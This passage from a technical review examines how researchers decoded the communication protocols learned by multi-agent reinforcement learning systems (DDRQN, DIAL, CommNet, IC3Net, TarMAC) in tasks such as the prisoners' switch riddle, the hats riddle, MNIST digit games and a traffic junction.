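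In the most useful experiment for decoding, the researchers trained some agents with the switch disabled. For about 3,500 episodes, the agents with a working switch did no better than those without one. After that they pulled ahead, and only they did better than telling on the last day. This is good evidence that the agents came to depend on the switch, though it doesn't show what "on" and "off" meant. The comparison also avoids the problem that Lowe and colleagues raise about removing a channel after training, because the agents without a working switch had never had one.

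The DIAL paper compares DIAL with RIAL, each with and without shared parameters. With three prisoners, all four versions learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and did much better than agents without a channel. The graph counts epochs instead of episodes, and the agents trained on 32 episodes at a time, so the true number may be larger. DIAL with shared parameters learned fastest. RIAL also succeeded without shared parameters, which DDRQN had not. The later paper changed several other things, including the type of recurrent network and the separate message output, so it is hard to say which change made the difference.

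Foerster and colleagues report that with four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters did best. DIAL without sharing did about as well as RIAL with sharing, and RIAL without sharing did no better than agents that couldn't communicate at all. They conclude that independent agents find it very hard to learn the same protocol.

### Four prisoners and one bit

With four prisoners, the light switch's two positions are too few to show how many have visited, because that number can be one, two or three while the game is still running.

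No rule can avoid this problem completely. Consider a prisoner who first visits on day nine, with no earlier visits to remember. If three others have been in the room, this prisoner should tell the warden. If two have, the prisoner should leave a signal that makes a newcomer on day ten tell. If only one has, the signal should make a newcomer stay silent. The prisoner needs to tell these three cases apart, but the light has only two states. Four prisoners therefore can't match the oracle, which would earn 0.78, and an agent that scores less may still be playing as well as the switch allows.

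DDRQN's average reward approached 90 per cent of the oracle's on most runs. On some runs, it did not do significantly better than telling on the last day, which would earn 0.56, or 72 per cent of the oracle's reward. Foerster and colleagues found that the prisoners typically used "on" for two visitors and "off" for three. The fourth prisoner to visit always told the warden, but about 5 per cent of the time someone told too early.

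This description leaves out what the agents did when only one prisoner had visited. One possible rule fits the numbers:

1. After day two, the switch shows whether one or two prisoners have visited, which is all it needs to show.
2. From day three, one position means three visitors and the other means two or fewer.
3. A later newcomer who finds "two or fewer" assumes that it was two, and changes the switch to "three".
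4. A later newcomer who finds "three" tells the warden.

The assumption in step 3 is wrong only if one prisoner was in the room on all of the first three days, which has a probability of (¼)² = 1/16. The second prisoner to visit then sets the switch to "three", and the third tells too early. Because the third prisoner doesn't always arrive in time, the team makes a false announcement in slightly fewer episodes, 6.1 per cent. It earns 0.68 on average, or 87 per cent of the oracle's reward. Both figures are close to what DDRQN achieved. False announcements would fall to about 4 per cent if the prisoner who was alone for the first three days corrected the switch on returning. Under this rule, the count of visitors is sometimes too high but never too low, so the team never misses the fourth visitor.

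The match shows only that a rule like this is plausible, since other rules could give similar numbers. The word "typically" also suggests that the agents' strategies varied between runs. The DIAL paper doesn't decode its four-prisoner agents. It gives their scores but no tree, so we don't know whether its best agents used a better code than DDRQN's or used the same kind of code more reliably.

### How well established is the three-prisoner decoding?

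The tree summarises 1,000 episodes, so the correlation between the switch and the number of visitors is not in doubt. The evidence for prediction is less complete, because neither paper reports how many of the episodes the tree fits exactly, and neither tests it on new ones.

The reward fills part of this gap. A prisoner who first enters the room on day three or later has only the date and the light to go by, and needs to know whether one or two others have already visited. This is true even for a prisoner who delays announcing that everyone has visited, because the warden may not pick anyone else before the game ends. If a team earns the maximum reward, the state in which the light is left on each of days two to five must therefore always distinguish these two cases. Optimal agents have to use this code or one of its relabellings. Few decodings have such strong support, which is possible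 here because the task is so small and the light is the only way for one prisoner to inform another while the game continues.

But the argument holds only if the agents are exactly optimal, which a learning curve can't show. Suppose that prisoners who first visit on day six ignore the light and always tell. They are wrong only if one other prisoner was in the room on all five previous days, which happens in 2 out of 243 episodes. This mistake would reduce the team's reward by about 1 per cent, too little to notice on the graph. Only about eight of the 1,000 sampled episodes would contain this situation, and the tree groups it with similar situations on days three to five, so the rule could easily be wrong about the last day without anyone noticing.

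An experimenter could settle this by flipping the light between visits and watching what the next prisoner does. Neither paper reports such a test, though disabling the switch shows that the channel as a whole matters. In the example with A, A, B, A and C, if the experimenter turns the light on after day two, the rule predicts that B will tell the warden on day three and the team will lose. If the experimenter turns it off after day four, C should turn it on and say nothing, and the episode should end with a reward of 0. A newcomer can find the light in either position in ordinary play, so the test wouldn't give the networks unfamiliar inputs.

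The papers also don't show where the rule is stored inside the networks. The hidden state must hold whether the prisoner has been in the room and roughly what day it is, but the researchers don't report looking for either.

The tree does well on the substitution test. A program that follows it earns exactly 0.74, as calculated above, and the trained networks reached the same level, as far as the graphs can show. The three-prisoner protocol is therefore almost fully interpretable, but there is no count of how often the agents depart from the rule.

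Later researchers have mostly used the riddle to test software and learning methods. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, used the three-prisoner version to study how much experience agents need. They point out that cooperative tasks like this often have many optimal policies, and that agents only need to learn one. *JaxMARL* (2023), a software library for multi-agent learning, includes the riddle as a "debugging tool". In its version the prisoner toggles the light instead of choosing on or off, so an analyst who recorded only the actions would also need to know whether the light was already on to read the code.

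IEEE NITK, a student group, reimplemented DIAL on the riddle and published an explanation of the method, but it reported no scores or decoded protocol, so its work doesn't independently check the decoding. The evidence that trained agents follow the six-line rule still comes from the two 2016 papers by the same four authors.

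## Were the codes in the hats riddle and the digit games decoded as fully?

Besides the switch riddle, Foerster and colleagues trained DDRQN on the hats riddle, and DIAL and RIAL on two games with handwritten digits. Their evidence about the code in the hats riddle is a count of how often the agents followed a known strategy. In one digit game they plotted the agents' messages, and in the other they worked out from the reward what the agents should send.

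### The hats riddle

In the hats riddle, an executioner lines up prisoners in single file and puts a red or blue hat on each. The prisoners can see the hats in front of them, but not their own or any behind. Starting at the back, each prisoner has to name the colour of their own hat, and everyone hears the answer but not whether it was right. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the team's reward is the number of right answers. The agents have no separate channel for messages, so each answer has to serve as both a guess and a message.

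The prisoner at the back speaks first and knows nothing about their own hat, so they will be right half the time whatever they say. They lose nothing by using the answer as a message. The best strategy is to report parity, which means whether the number of blue hats in front is even or odd. Suppose that "blue" stands for even and "red" for odd. With three prisoners, numbered from the back, there are four cases:

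| Hats of prisoners 2 and 3 | Blue hats that prisoner 1 sees | Prisoner 1 says | Prisoner 2 says | Prisoner 3 says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 2 | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Blue, red | 1 | Red | Blue | Red |
| Red, blue | 1 | Red | Red | Blue |
| Red, red | 0 | Blue | Red | Red |

In the second row, prisoner 1 sees one blue hat and says "red". Prisoner 2 now knows that prisoner 1 sees an odd number of blue hats, sees no blue hat in front, and concludes that their own hat is blue. Prisoner 3 has heard that the number is odd and that prisoner 2 has a blue hat, so prisoner 3's hat must be red.

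The same method works for a line of any length, and for more colours. In *Yet Another Hat Game*, Paterson and Stinson (2010) number the colours from 0 to *q* − 1. The first prisoner adds up the numbers of the hats in front and announces the remainder after dividing by *q*. Everyone else can then work out their own colour by subtraction. With two colours and *n* prisoners, the average reward is *n* − ½, and no strategy can do better because the first prisoner always has a one-in-two chance of being right.

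If everyone after the first prisoner is always right, the team must be using parity. Each of these prisoners knows every other hat except the first prisoner's, either by seeing it or by hearing its owner's correct answer. Only the first answer can tell them their own colour, so it has to change whenever any single hat in front changes. The only codes that do this are parity and its relabelling, with "red" for even.

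### How often the agents used parity

Foerster and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the parity of the hats it saw. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, explained below.

| Prisoners | First answer matches parity | Share of the best reward that depends on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 52.6% | 4.3% |
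| 16 | 50.8% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 2.6% |

With three and five prisoners, the first agent always encoded parity, which is strong evidence for the sender's half of the protocol. The researchers didn't list the later agents' responses in the same way, but the rewards were close to the best possible, so those agents must have used the parity correctly nearly all the time.

The paper also calls the encoding "almost perfect" for eight prisoners, which is too generous because the first answer was wrong about parity in one case out of five. If the errors were equally common for even and odd, the answer carried only about 0.27 of a possible 1 bit of information about parity.

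With twelve or more prisoners, agreement was close to 50 per cent, which is what an answer unrelated to parity would give, such as always saying "blue" or naming the colour of the next prisoner's hat. Foerster and colleagues state that the larger teams did not encode parity and learned a different solution, which was still close to optimal. The table alone can't confirm this because it doesn't separate the runs. The reversed parity code would score 0, so averaging runs that had settled on opposite versions of the code could, in principle, also give a figure near 50 per cent.

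The agents could drop the key message and lose so little because the parity strategy recovers quickly from a mistake. If prisoner 1 wrongly says "blue" in the second row of the three-prisoner table, prisoner 2 thinks that the number of blue hats is even, sees none, and wrongly says "red". Prisoner 3 has heard "blue" for even and "red" for prisoner 2's hat, and correctly says "red". The two mistakes cancel out, so in a longer line everyone after prisoner 2 would also be right.

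If the first of twenty prisoners answers at random and the others follow the parity strategy, the first two are each right half the time and the other eighteen are always right. The average is 19 correct answers, compared with a maximum of 19.5. In effect, the second prisoner reports the parity instead of the first. The last column of the table gives the loss for each length of line, which is always half a correct answer on average. That is a fifth of the best reward for three prisoners but less than 3 per cent for twenty.

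This may partly explain why teams in longer lines stopped using parity. The researchers moved on to longer lines whenever performance was near optimal, and the longer the line, the closer a team could get to optimal without help from the first prisoner. Parity is also hard to compute, since misreading one hat out of nineteen reverses the answer.

There is no evidence that DDRQN's agents used this particular strategy. Foerster and colleagues believe that in the longer lines several agents, not only the first, were passing on information about other hats. That would fit this strategy, but it would also fit many others, and the researchers did not decode the one the agents learned. The reward does rule out some simple strategies. For example, if the prisoners worked in pairs, with the one behind naming the colour of the hat directly in front, a line of twenty would average only 15 right answers.

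The first of twenty prisoners can see 2¹⁹ = 524,288 arrangements of hats, few enough for a computer to feed them all to a small network and record the answers. It would be harder to find a short rule that fits all those answers. A better start might be to change one answer in the line and record which later agents change theirs, because that would at least show whose answers affect later ones.

### Four bits for ten digits

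Both digit games use MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Multi-step MNIST is the game from the test of channel noise. Two agents each see one image and have to guess the digit in the other's. They exchange one bit per step for five steps, but the last bit arrives too late to be used, so each agent gets exactly the four bits it needs. The team earns 0.5 for each correct guess.

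Each agent has to remember the bits it has received until the final step. RIAL failed to learn the game, but Foerster and colleagues report that DIAL reached optimal performance.

They decoded the messages by sampling 1,000 episodes and plotting the bit that agent 1 sent at each of the four steps against the digit it had seen. The plot has ten rows and four columns, and each row gives the codeword for one digit. If the row for 3 were 0, 1, 1, 0, the agent would send those bits in that order whenever it saw a 3. An analyst has to keep the steps separate, as with the days in the switch riddle.

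Four bits make 16 codewords. The number of ways to give each of the ten digits its own codeword is

16 × 15 × 14 × … × 7 = 16! ÷ 6! = 29,059,430,400

All of these roughly 29 billion codes earn the same reward, provided both agents use the same one. An analyst can therefore read the table after training, but can't predict it from the rules of the game. In the hats riddle, by contrast, a perfect team must be using one of only two codes.

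Swapping 0 and 1 at any step, or sending the same bits in a different order, gives a code with the same structure. Each code has 2⁴ × 4! = 384 such variations, so the 29 billion codes include about 76 million different structures.

The individual bits don't need to have a simple meaning either. Only about 1 in 80 of the possible codes has a bit that stands for odd or even. The codes that networks learn aren't random, and digits that look alike might well get similar codewords. Even so, in most codes each bit just divides the ten digits into two arbitrary groups. The code is still short enough to follow, because a person can look up a codeword in a table of ten rows without knowing why it was chosen.

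### What the digit table could miss

The table has one row per digit, but the agents see images, and two people can write a 1 differently. Ten digits also leave six of the sixteen codewords spare. The agents could use one codeword for an upright 1 and another for a slanted 1 without losing any reward, as long as the receiver answered "1" to both. A single row for 1 would not show which codeword went with which style.

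Other agents trained on the same images have sent such details. *EGG* (2019), which introduced a software toolkit for communication games, describes a game in which a sender sees an image of a digit and a receiver has to reconstruct it. The first symbol of the message tended to indicate the digit. After one particular first symbol, the second encoded the tilt of a 1. The receiver needed that angle to draw the image, whereas agents in multi-step MNIST would earn no extra reward for sending it.

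*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) measures how well digits account for messages. It groups images that produce the same message, then calculates the percentage of images that show the most common digit in their group. This "message purity" is the highest accuracy possible when guessing the digit from the message alone. Purity was nearly perfect when the receiver had to reconstruct the image, even though training didn't use the digit labels. It was much lower when the receiver had to pick out the sender's image from a set, again without labels in training, although those agents succeeded at their task.

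Multi-step MNIST is safer in this respect because the reward depends directly on the digit. The receiver can't infer the digit from its own image, so if it guesses correctly 95 per cent of the time, the messages must identify the digit at least that reliably. The high reward therefore supports the table, although two codewords could still stand for the same digit.

The agents could also have used a code that the plot would not have shown. They send their bits at the same time, so from the second step on, an agent could reverse its bit whenever the last bit it received was a 1. The other agent knows which bit it sent, so it could undo the reversal. The reward would be the same, but the bits after the first step could look random when plotted against the sender's digit. Foerster and colleagues concluded from their plot that the agents had learned a binary code for the digits, so presumably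 the agents didn't do this much.

The plot shows only the sender's half of the protocol. The receiver's half follows from the reward, since an agent that guesses correctly must in effect be looking up the codeword in the same table. The researchers don't report testing this by changing a codeword during an episode. If the codeword for 3 replaced the one for 8, the receiver should guess 3.

### Colour or parity?

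In colour-digit MNIST, each agent sees a digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then chooses 0 or 1 as its action. The reward for each agent is

r = 2 × (−1)^(u + c + d′) + (−1)^(u + d + c′)

where *u* is the agent's action, *c* and *d* are its own colour (0 or 1) and digit, and *c′* and *d′* are the other agent's. The team receives the sum of both agents' rewards. Each term is positive if the numbers in its exponent add up to an even total, and negative otherwise. Only the parity of a digit affects the reward, because changing a 3 to a 7 leaves every total odd or even as before.

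The agent knows *c* and *d*. If the message gives the parity of *d′*, the agent can always choose *u* so that the first term is +2. If the message gives the colour *c′*, the agent can only guarantee that the second term is +1. In either case, the other term is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages zero.

Suppose that red is 0 and green is 1, and that the agent sees a red 4:

| Other agent's digit | Action if told parity | Reward | Action if told colour | Reward |
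|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Red 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Green 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | 2 | | 1 |

Knowing the other agent's parity is therefore worth twice as much as knowing its colour, and as much as knowing both. An agent that knew both would still choose the action that makes the first term +2, because the second term is never large enough to outweigh it. The team can average 4 with one bit in each direction, which is as good as the best possible score for agents that see everything.

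Foerster and colleagues explain that the agents must agree to send either colour or parity, and that sending parity earns a higher reward. They report that parameter sharing was crucial for reaching the optimal protocol. But they don't publish a table of messages for this game, so their claim about what the agents sent is based on the reward. Foerster's doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes both digit games again, but the only code it plots is still the one from multi-step MNIST.

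The reward is quite strong evidence that both agents send their parity, because a team can't reach the best possible average any other way. If a message left any doubt about the sender's parity, the receiver would sometimes get the sign of the larger term wrong. The reward doesn't indicate whether a 1 means odd or even, and the two agents could use opposite conventions, so there are four perfect codes.

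The agents must recognise the digits from images, so even a team with a perfect code would lose some reward by misreading them. A slightly lower score could mean that the agents sometimes mistake a 4 for a 9, or that the code treats one digit wrongly. An analyst could tell these two causes apart by making a table of twenty rows, one for each digit in each colour, and checking whether the errors occur only in badly written examples.

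The same table would help explain why RIAL did much worse than DIAL in this game. Foerster and colleagues describe RIAL's performance as fluctuating around local minima, which are poor protocols that are hard to improve by small changes. Sending colour is an obvious candidate, though this is a guess without a record of the messages. It earns half the maximum, and neither agent would gain by changing only its sending rule or only its response.

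### How the decodings compare

| Game | What the researchers listed | What follows from the reward | What remains unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hats, 3 or 5 prisoners | How often the first answer matched parity | Later agents use the parity correctly | The later agents' responses, case by case |
| Hats, 8 prisoners | The same, with 20.4% of answers not matching | Most later answers are still right | Why the first answer departs from parity |
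| Hats, 12 to 20 prisoners | The same, with agreement close to chance | Some answers carry information about other hats | The code that replaced parity |
| Multi-step MNIST | Agent 1's four bits for each digit | The receiver can look up the codewords | Any differences between images of the same digit |
| Colour-digit MNIST | No messages | An optimal team sends parity | Which bit means odd, and any exceptions |

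Multi-step MNIST has the most complete decoding of the three games. It also most needed a table, because a perfect score leaves at least 29 billion possible codes. In the hats riddle or colour-digit MNIST, a perfect score would be enough to identify the code, apart from its labels. The longer hats games have neither a perfect score nor a table, so their code is still unknown.

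## What do CommNet's communication vectors mean?

CommNet's agents exchange vectors of real numbers, which almost never repeat exactly. An analyst therefore has to look for groups of similar vectors instead of listing each message in a table, as is possible with the codewords in the digit games. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) introduced CommNet in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* and tried to interpret its messages in two tasks, a traffic junction and a game with levers.

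### How the messages reach the other agents

A CommNet agent doesn't compose a separate message. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states and uses it to update its own. With J agents, the two update equations are

- hⱼ′ = f(hⱼ, cⱼ)
- cⱼ′ = (sum of hₖ′ over every agent k except j) ÷ (J − 1)

where hⱼ is agent j's hidden state, cⱼ is what it receives, and the dash marks the new values. All agents share the network f. Recurrent versions of CommNet do one update per time-step. The version without memory does two before each action. As in DIAL, gradients flow back through the channel to the sender, but nothing rounds the messages to bits afterwards.

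In the simplest version, f is a single layer:

hⱼ′ = φ(H hⱼ + C cⱼ)

H and C are learned matrices, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. H controls what an agent keeps from its own hidden state, and C controls what it takes from the others. Multiplying the average hidden state by C gives the same result as multiplying each hidden state by C and then averaging, so each sender has its own identifiable contribution, C hₖ, which is its communication vector.

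An agent's hidden state can be far from zero while its communication vector is zero. For example, if hidden states have two numbers and C ignores the first, the very different states (3, 0) and (−5, 0) both produce a communication vector of zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call an agent "silent" when its communication vector is close to zero.

Suppose nine of ten cars are silent and the tenth has the communication vector (9, 0). Each silent car averages that vector with the near-zero vectors of the eight other silent cars, and gets about (1, 0). If there were just two cars, the receiver would get (9, 0).

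If all the cars speak, a receiver gets the average of nine vectors and can't see who sent what. An average of (1, 0) could come from one car sending (9, 0) or three cars sending (3, 0), with the rest sending zeros, or from all nine sending (1, 0). If two cars send (9, 0) and (−9, 0), their vectors cancel out, which looks the same to the receiver as silence.

### The traffic junction

In the main version of the task, two two-way roads cross on a grid of 14 × 14 cells. New cars arrive at random from all four directions, with at most ten on the grid at once. Each car follows a fixed route and can either move forward one cell (gas) or stay where it is (brake). It can see other cars only in the 3 × 3 cells around it, but it can communicate with every car on the grid. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

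The team loses 10 points for each collision. At each step, it also loses 0.01 points per car for every step since that car arrived, so a car that takes 15 steps to cross instead of 14 loses the team about 0.15 more points. A collision is therefore about as bad as 70 such delays. Braking is worthwhile even for a warning that is usually a false alarm, so the messages don't have to be very precise.

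Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with agents that had no communication channel and with agents trained by policy gradient to send discrete symbols. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed, averaged over five training runs. An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information for longer than a standard one.

| Type of network | No communication | Discrete symbols | CommNet |
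|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20.6 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Simple recurrent | 19.5 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| LSTM | 9.4 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Communication mattered more when the cars could see less. With no vision, CommNet still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. It helped much less on a harder map with four connected junctions, where the failure rate fell from 26.9 to 22.5 per cent.

### Clusters, silence and right of way

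Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded the cars' hidden states and communication vectors, which have 50 numbers each. They plotted them along the first two directions found by principal component analysis, which are the direction in which the vectors vary most and the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most.

The hidden states were spread widely across their plot, while the communication vectors formed much tighter clusters. Most communication vectors were close to zero, including many from cars whose hidden states were not. The researchers concluded that a car often doesn't pass on information in its hidden state. They suggested that the shared channel could be the reason, since the cars couldn't understand each other if they all talked at once.

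To find out what clusters A, B and C meant, they ran the simulation with only two cars and recorded both cars' vectors and locations whenever one of them braked. A car consistently sent vectors from cluster A at one location, from cluster B at another, and from cluster C at either of two locations. Each cluster was also strongly correlated with the other car braking at certain places relevant to avoiding a collision. This suggests that a vector from cluster A means "I am here", and that a car at one of those places responds by letting the sender pass.

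The researchers also mapped the average length of the communication vectors and the places where cars braked. On each of the four roads into the junction, the vectors were longer on average at one location than elsewhere. Cars coming from the left never gave way to cars from other directions.

This looks like a right-of-way rule, probably an arbitrary one. The junction has the same layout from every side, so another team could just as well have given priority to cars from the top. All four roads have a location with a strong signal, so the rule can't be a simple ranking of the roads in which cars signal only to make others give way. Under that rule, cars from the lowest-ranked road would have no need to signal, because nobody would give way to them.

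### The lever game

The lever game has 500 agents and five levers. In each round, five agents chosen at random each pull a lever at the same time, and the reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent knows only its own identity number, from 1 to 500.

CommNet agents covered 94 per cent of the levers on average when they learned from the reward. They covered 99 per cent when the researchers trained them to copy a solution in which the agent with the lowest number pulls the first lever, the next lowest pulls the second, and so on. Agents without communication covered 59 per cent with either training method.

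That baseline, at 59 per cent, is weaker than random choice. If five agents choose levers at random, the chance that nobody pulls a particular lever is (4/5)⁵, or about 33 per cent, so they cover 67 per cent of the levers on average. This is about the best that agents can do without communication. CommNet's advantage is therefore somewhat smaller than the comparison with 59 per cent suggests, though still large.

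Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the agents that had learned to copy the solution, and coloured each point by the agent's identity number. The colours changed smoothly across the plot, which the researchers took as a sign that the agents were communicating their identities. But each agent gets its own number as an input, so its hidden state would probably reflect that number even if it received no messages. The agents' score is better evidence of communication, because an agent can't work out its place in the order without learning something about the other agents' numbers.

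The agents also need more than the average identity number. Suppose agent 250 is playing with agents 100, 200, 300 and 400. Their average is 250, and two of them have lower numbers, so agent 250 should pull the third lever. If the others are 10, 260, 330 and 400, the average is still 250, but only one has a lower number, so agent 250 should pull the second lever. The hidden state, which has 128 numbers in this game, could record whether the agent's identity is above 10, above 20 and so on. The averages would then show how many agents are above each threshold. The plot doesn't show whether the agents do anything like this, and there is no plot for the agents that learned from the reward, which may have used a different solution.

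### How much the junction plots show

The clusters are evidence of correlation, the weakest of the four levels of decoding, and there are several reasons to interpret them cautiously.

A plot of two components leaves out the other 48, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues don't report how much of the variation the two capture. Vectors that look like a single cluster could split into several groups along one of the omitted components. The vectors also come from "multiple runs". Combining them is harmless if the runs are episodes with the same trained team, but if they are separately trained teams, two clusters could be different teams' signals for the same thing.

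Recording data only when a car brakes is a bigger problem. Suppose a car sends a vector from cluster A on 200 steps and the other car brakes on 20 of them. The recording would contain only those 20 steps, plus any on which the sender braked, so the vector would seem to cause braking far more reliably than it does. An analyst also needs the steps on which neither car braked to find out what the vector does.

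The probe also changes the strength of the signal. With two cars, each receives the other's full vector, but with ten, each receives the average of the other nine vectors, so any one car's vector is scaled down to a ninth. A car that brakes in response to a cluster A vector when only one other car is present might not brake in heavier traffic.

The researchers don't report changing a vector to see whether the other car still brakes. Cars that are close together can see each other, so some of the braking may be unrelated to the messages.

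The "silent" vectors are also hard to interpret. A short vector can still affect a car that is almost equally likely to choose gas or brake, and nine short vectors that point the same way have the same effect as one vector nine times as long. Silence can also be informative, because receiving almost nothing might indicate that no other car is at any of the four important locations and lead a car to drive on.

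### Do agents choose to be silent?

Agents can all speak at once even when their messages are averaged. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) decodes a CommNet-style channel on which they do. Three agents each get one of eight labels and have to say how many of the others have the same label. Each agent sends a message of four numbers and receives the average of the other two agents' messages.

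The agents used only two of the four numbers. When these two are plotted against each other, the eight messages lie on a curve, which Vanneste and colleagues fitted with an exponential function for one number and a logarithmic function for the other. The curve matters because if the messages were evenly spaced along a straight line, the first and third would have the same average as two copies of the second. On a suitable curve, these averages differ.

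All but two of the 36 possible pairs of labels have clearly different averages. The published table of messages shows that the exceptions are a pair of 0s, which averages (2.03, 1.91), and a 6 with a 7, which averages (2.05, 1.86). The table is a much more complete decoding than the one for the junction, because it lists the message for every possible input. It also shows that agents can learn a code that stays informative after averaging, at least in a small task that lasts a single step.

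*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, a system in which agents can explicitly choose to stay silent. Each agent has a gate that multiplies its hidden state by 0 or 1 before the system averages the hidden states. A small network sets the gate from the agent's hidden state and is trained by policy gradient. Each agent also gets its own reward instead of a shared one.

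One test of the gate used a game in which predators search a grid for a prey that stays still. The prey was trained along with the predators and earned a reward for each step until a predator caught it. It learned to keep its gate closed, since sending its hidden state could reveal its location. When the predators competed for the reward, they communicated mostly before reaching the prey and then stopped. When they all benefited from every predator reaching the prey, they kept their gates open almost all the time.

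Cars at the junction share an interest too, so IC3Net gives little reason to expect them to close their gates. Singh and colleagues fixed the gates open for that task, so we don't know whether the cars would close them. Open gates would still be consistent with the CommNet plots, since an agent can leave its gate open and send a vector close to zero.

In their junction experiments, the cars had no vision, and on the 14 × 14 map cars without communication succeeded only 3.4 per cent of the time. IC3Net, which is essentially CommNet with individual rewards when its gates are open, reached 89.3 per cent, so its cars must have relied heavily on the messages. CommNet reached only 54.3 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that Sukhbaatar and colleagues had reported for cars without vision.

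### What happens when messages are removed

If silent agents have no useful information to send, blocking many messages should not reduce reward. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) reports that training agents with gates and a penalty for each message cut communication by 75 per cent without any loss of performance.

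That result comes from a predator–prey game with ten agents, and from TarMAC's way of combining messages. CommNet did worse:

| System | Messages per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 14% |
| CommNet, no penalty | 711 | 79% |
| CommNet, low penalty | 89 | 50% |
| CommNet, high penalty | 25 | 59% |
| TarMAC, no penalty | 711 | 81% |
| TarMAC, low penalty | 182 | 83% |

The CommNet agents also sent fewer messages than the TarMAC agents, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with a cut of exactly 75 per cent. They still succeeded in 59 per cent of episodes with less than 4 per cent of the messages. But because they learned with the penalty in place, they may have developed a different code, so we can't infer from this result how many of the original 711 messages were unnecessary.

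In another of their games, one agent knows a secret that stays the same for the whole episode, and the others need to learn it. One message from that agent would be enough. With IC3Net's gate, CommNet's averaging and no penalty, the agent with the secret sent about 52 messages, and each of the others sent about 40 even though they had nothing useful to report, so reward alone didn't teach these agents to keep their gates closed. With a penalty, the agent with the secret sent about 3 messages and the others sent almost none, but the agents who needed the secret also earned less.

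Which messages are kept also matters. In a navigation game where each of two agents knows only the other's destination, agents that sent every message took 14.8 steps on average. They took 16.4 steps when a learned gate let 29 per cent of messages through, and 22.2 when a random gate let 30 per cent through.

Testing trained agents gives more information about the code they already use. In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested IC3Net with its gates open at the junction, using cars that had no vision. They called a message "null" if it changed the reward by no more than about 0.001. On the easy map 53 per cent of messages were null, and on the hard map 54 per cent.

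This is the best evidence that much of the communication at the junction is unnecessary, but it doesn't confirm that CommNet's short vectors are the unnecessary ones, because the researchers didn't sort the messages by length. A large share of null messages can also mean that agents haven't learned to communicate. With discrete messages, IC3Net learned the task less well, and 96 per cent of its messages on the medium map were null.

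A team may be able to do without any one of several messages but not without all of them. If two cars send the same warning, either can stay silent, but not both. Karten and colleagues found a related effect, in which some null messages became removable only after others had been removed. They also blocked all the null messages in their own model, whose agents are trained to send enough information to reconstruct what everyone sees. The model did as well as before while sending 61 per cent of its messages on the easy map and 46 per cent on the hard one, though these figures varied a lot between training runs.

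### Later evidence from the junction

Another study from the same group supports the idea that cars communicate their location. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) gave cars without vision a limited set of vectors, then mapped where the cars were when they sent each one. Most vectors stood for several locations, often in the same lane. Cars sent the same vector whether they were about to move or brake, so the messages indicated a car's location rather than its next action.

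The cars tended to announce themselves on arrival, then communicated only at key points. They often used a vector that seemed to carry no information, and the researchers estimated that at least 30 per cent of messages could be blocked. When the researchers trained cars to communicate about a quarter of the time, the success rate on the medium map fell only from 95.9 to 93.1 per cent. The maps still show only correlations, and these agents used a different kind of message, so the maps don't confirm what clusters A, B and C meant.

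*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) describes a similar pattern, in which cars communicated most while approaching and crossing the junction and less once they had passed it. Its results also suggest that agents may not use a channel even when they have one. In a version with heavier traffic and restricted vision, IC3Net succeeded 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for agents without communication.

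Nobody seems to have reanalysed CommNet's own vectors in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, Kaman's *When to Communicate* (2026), studies IC3Net's gate, which it calls a black box. It found that the share of messages the gate let through fluctuated throughout training in the predator–prey game. In Kaman's runs on the largest grid, IC3Net took about 75 steps to finish, compared with the 52.4 that Singh and colleagues reported. Kaman attributes the gap to tuning that the original paper didn't describe. But the gap was similar on a smaller grid (27.2 steps against 13.0), and CommNet also did much worse there than in the original paper, so the two set-ups may differ in some other way.

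CommNet's vectors still need to be tested in the way newer systems have been. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) studies agents that plan paths around one another. It removes parts of their messages, or shuffles the messages between agents, without retraining the agents, to find out which parts they rely on.

Shuffling wouldn't reveal much about CommNet. Each car receives the average of everyone else's hidden states, so if ten cars swapped hidden states on the channel, at most one of the nine in each average would change. A better test would repeat the two-car probe but replace the vector from a car at cluster A's location with one the same car sends from elsewhere. If the usual reading is right, the other car should stop braking.

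## What do TarMAC's attention weights show about who listens to whom?

A CommNet agent receives an equally weighted average from all senders, so the channel doesn't show whose information the agent uses. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) replaced the equal weights with attention weights that depend on both the sender and the receiver. An analyst can print these weights at every step, and Das and colleagues describe the resulting strategies as "interpretable and intuitive".

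TarMAC's attention weights show the exact share of each message in what a receiver takes in. They don't show what the messages contain or what the receiver does with them.

### Signatures, queries and values

A TarMAC message has two parts. The signature is a list of 16 numbers that affects who takes in the message, and the value, usually 32 numbers, is what they take in. At the next step, each receiver computes a query, also 16 numbers, from its hidden state, and compares it with every signature. For receiver j and sender i:

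- score: sⱼᵢ = (qⱼ · kᵢ) ÷ √16
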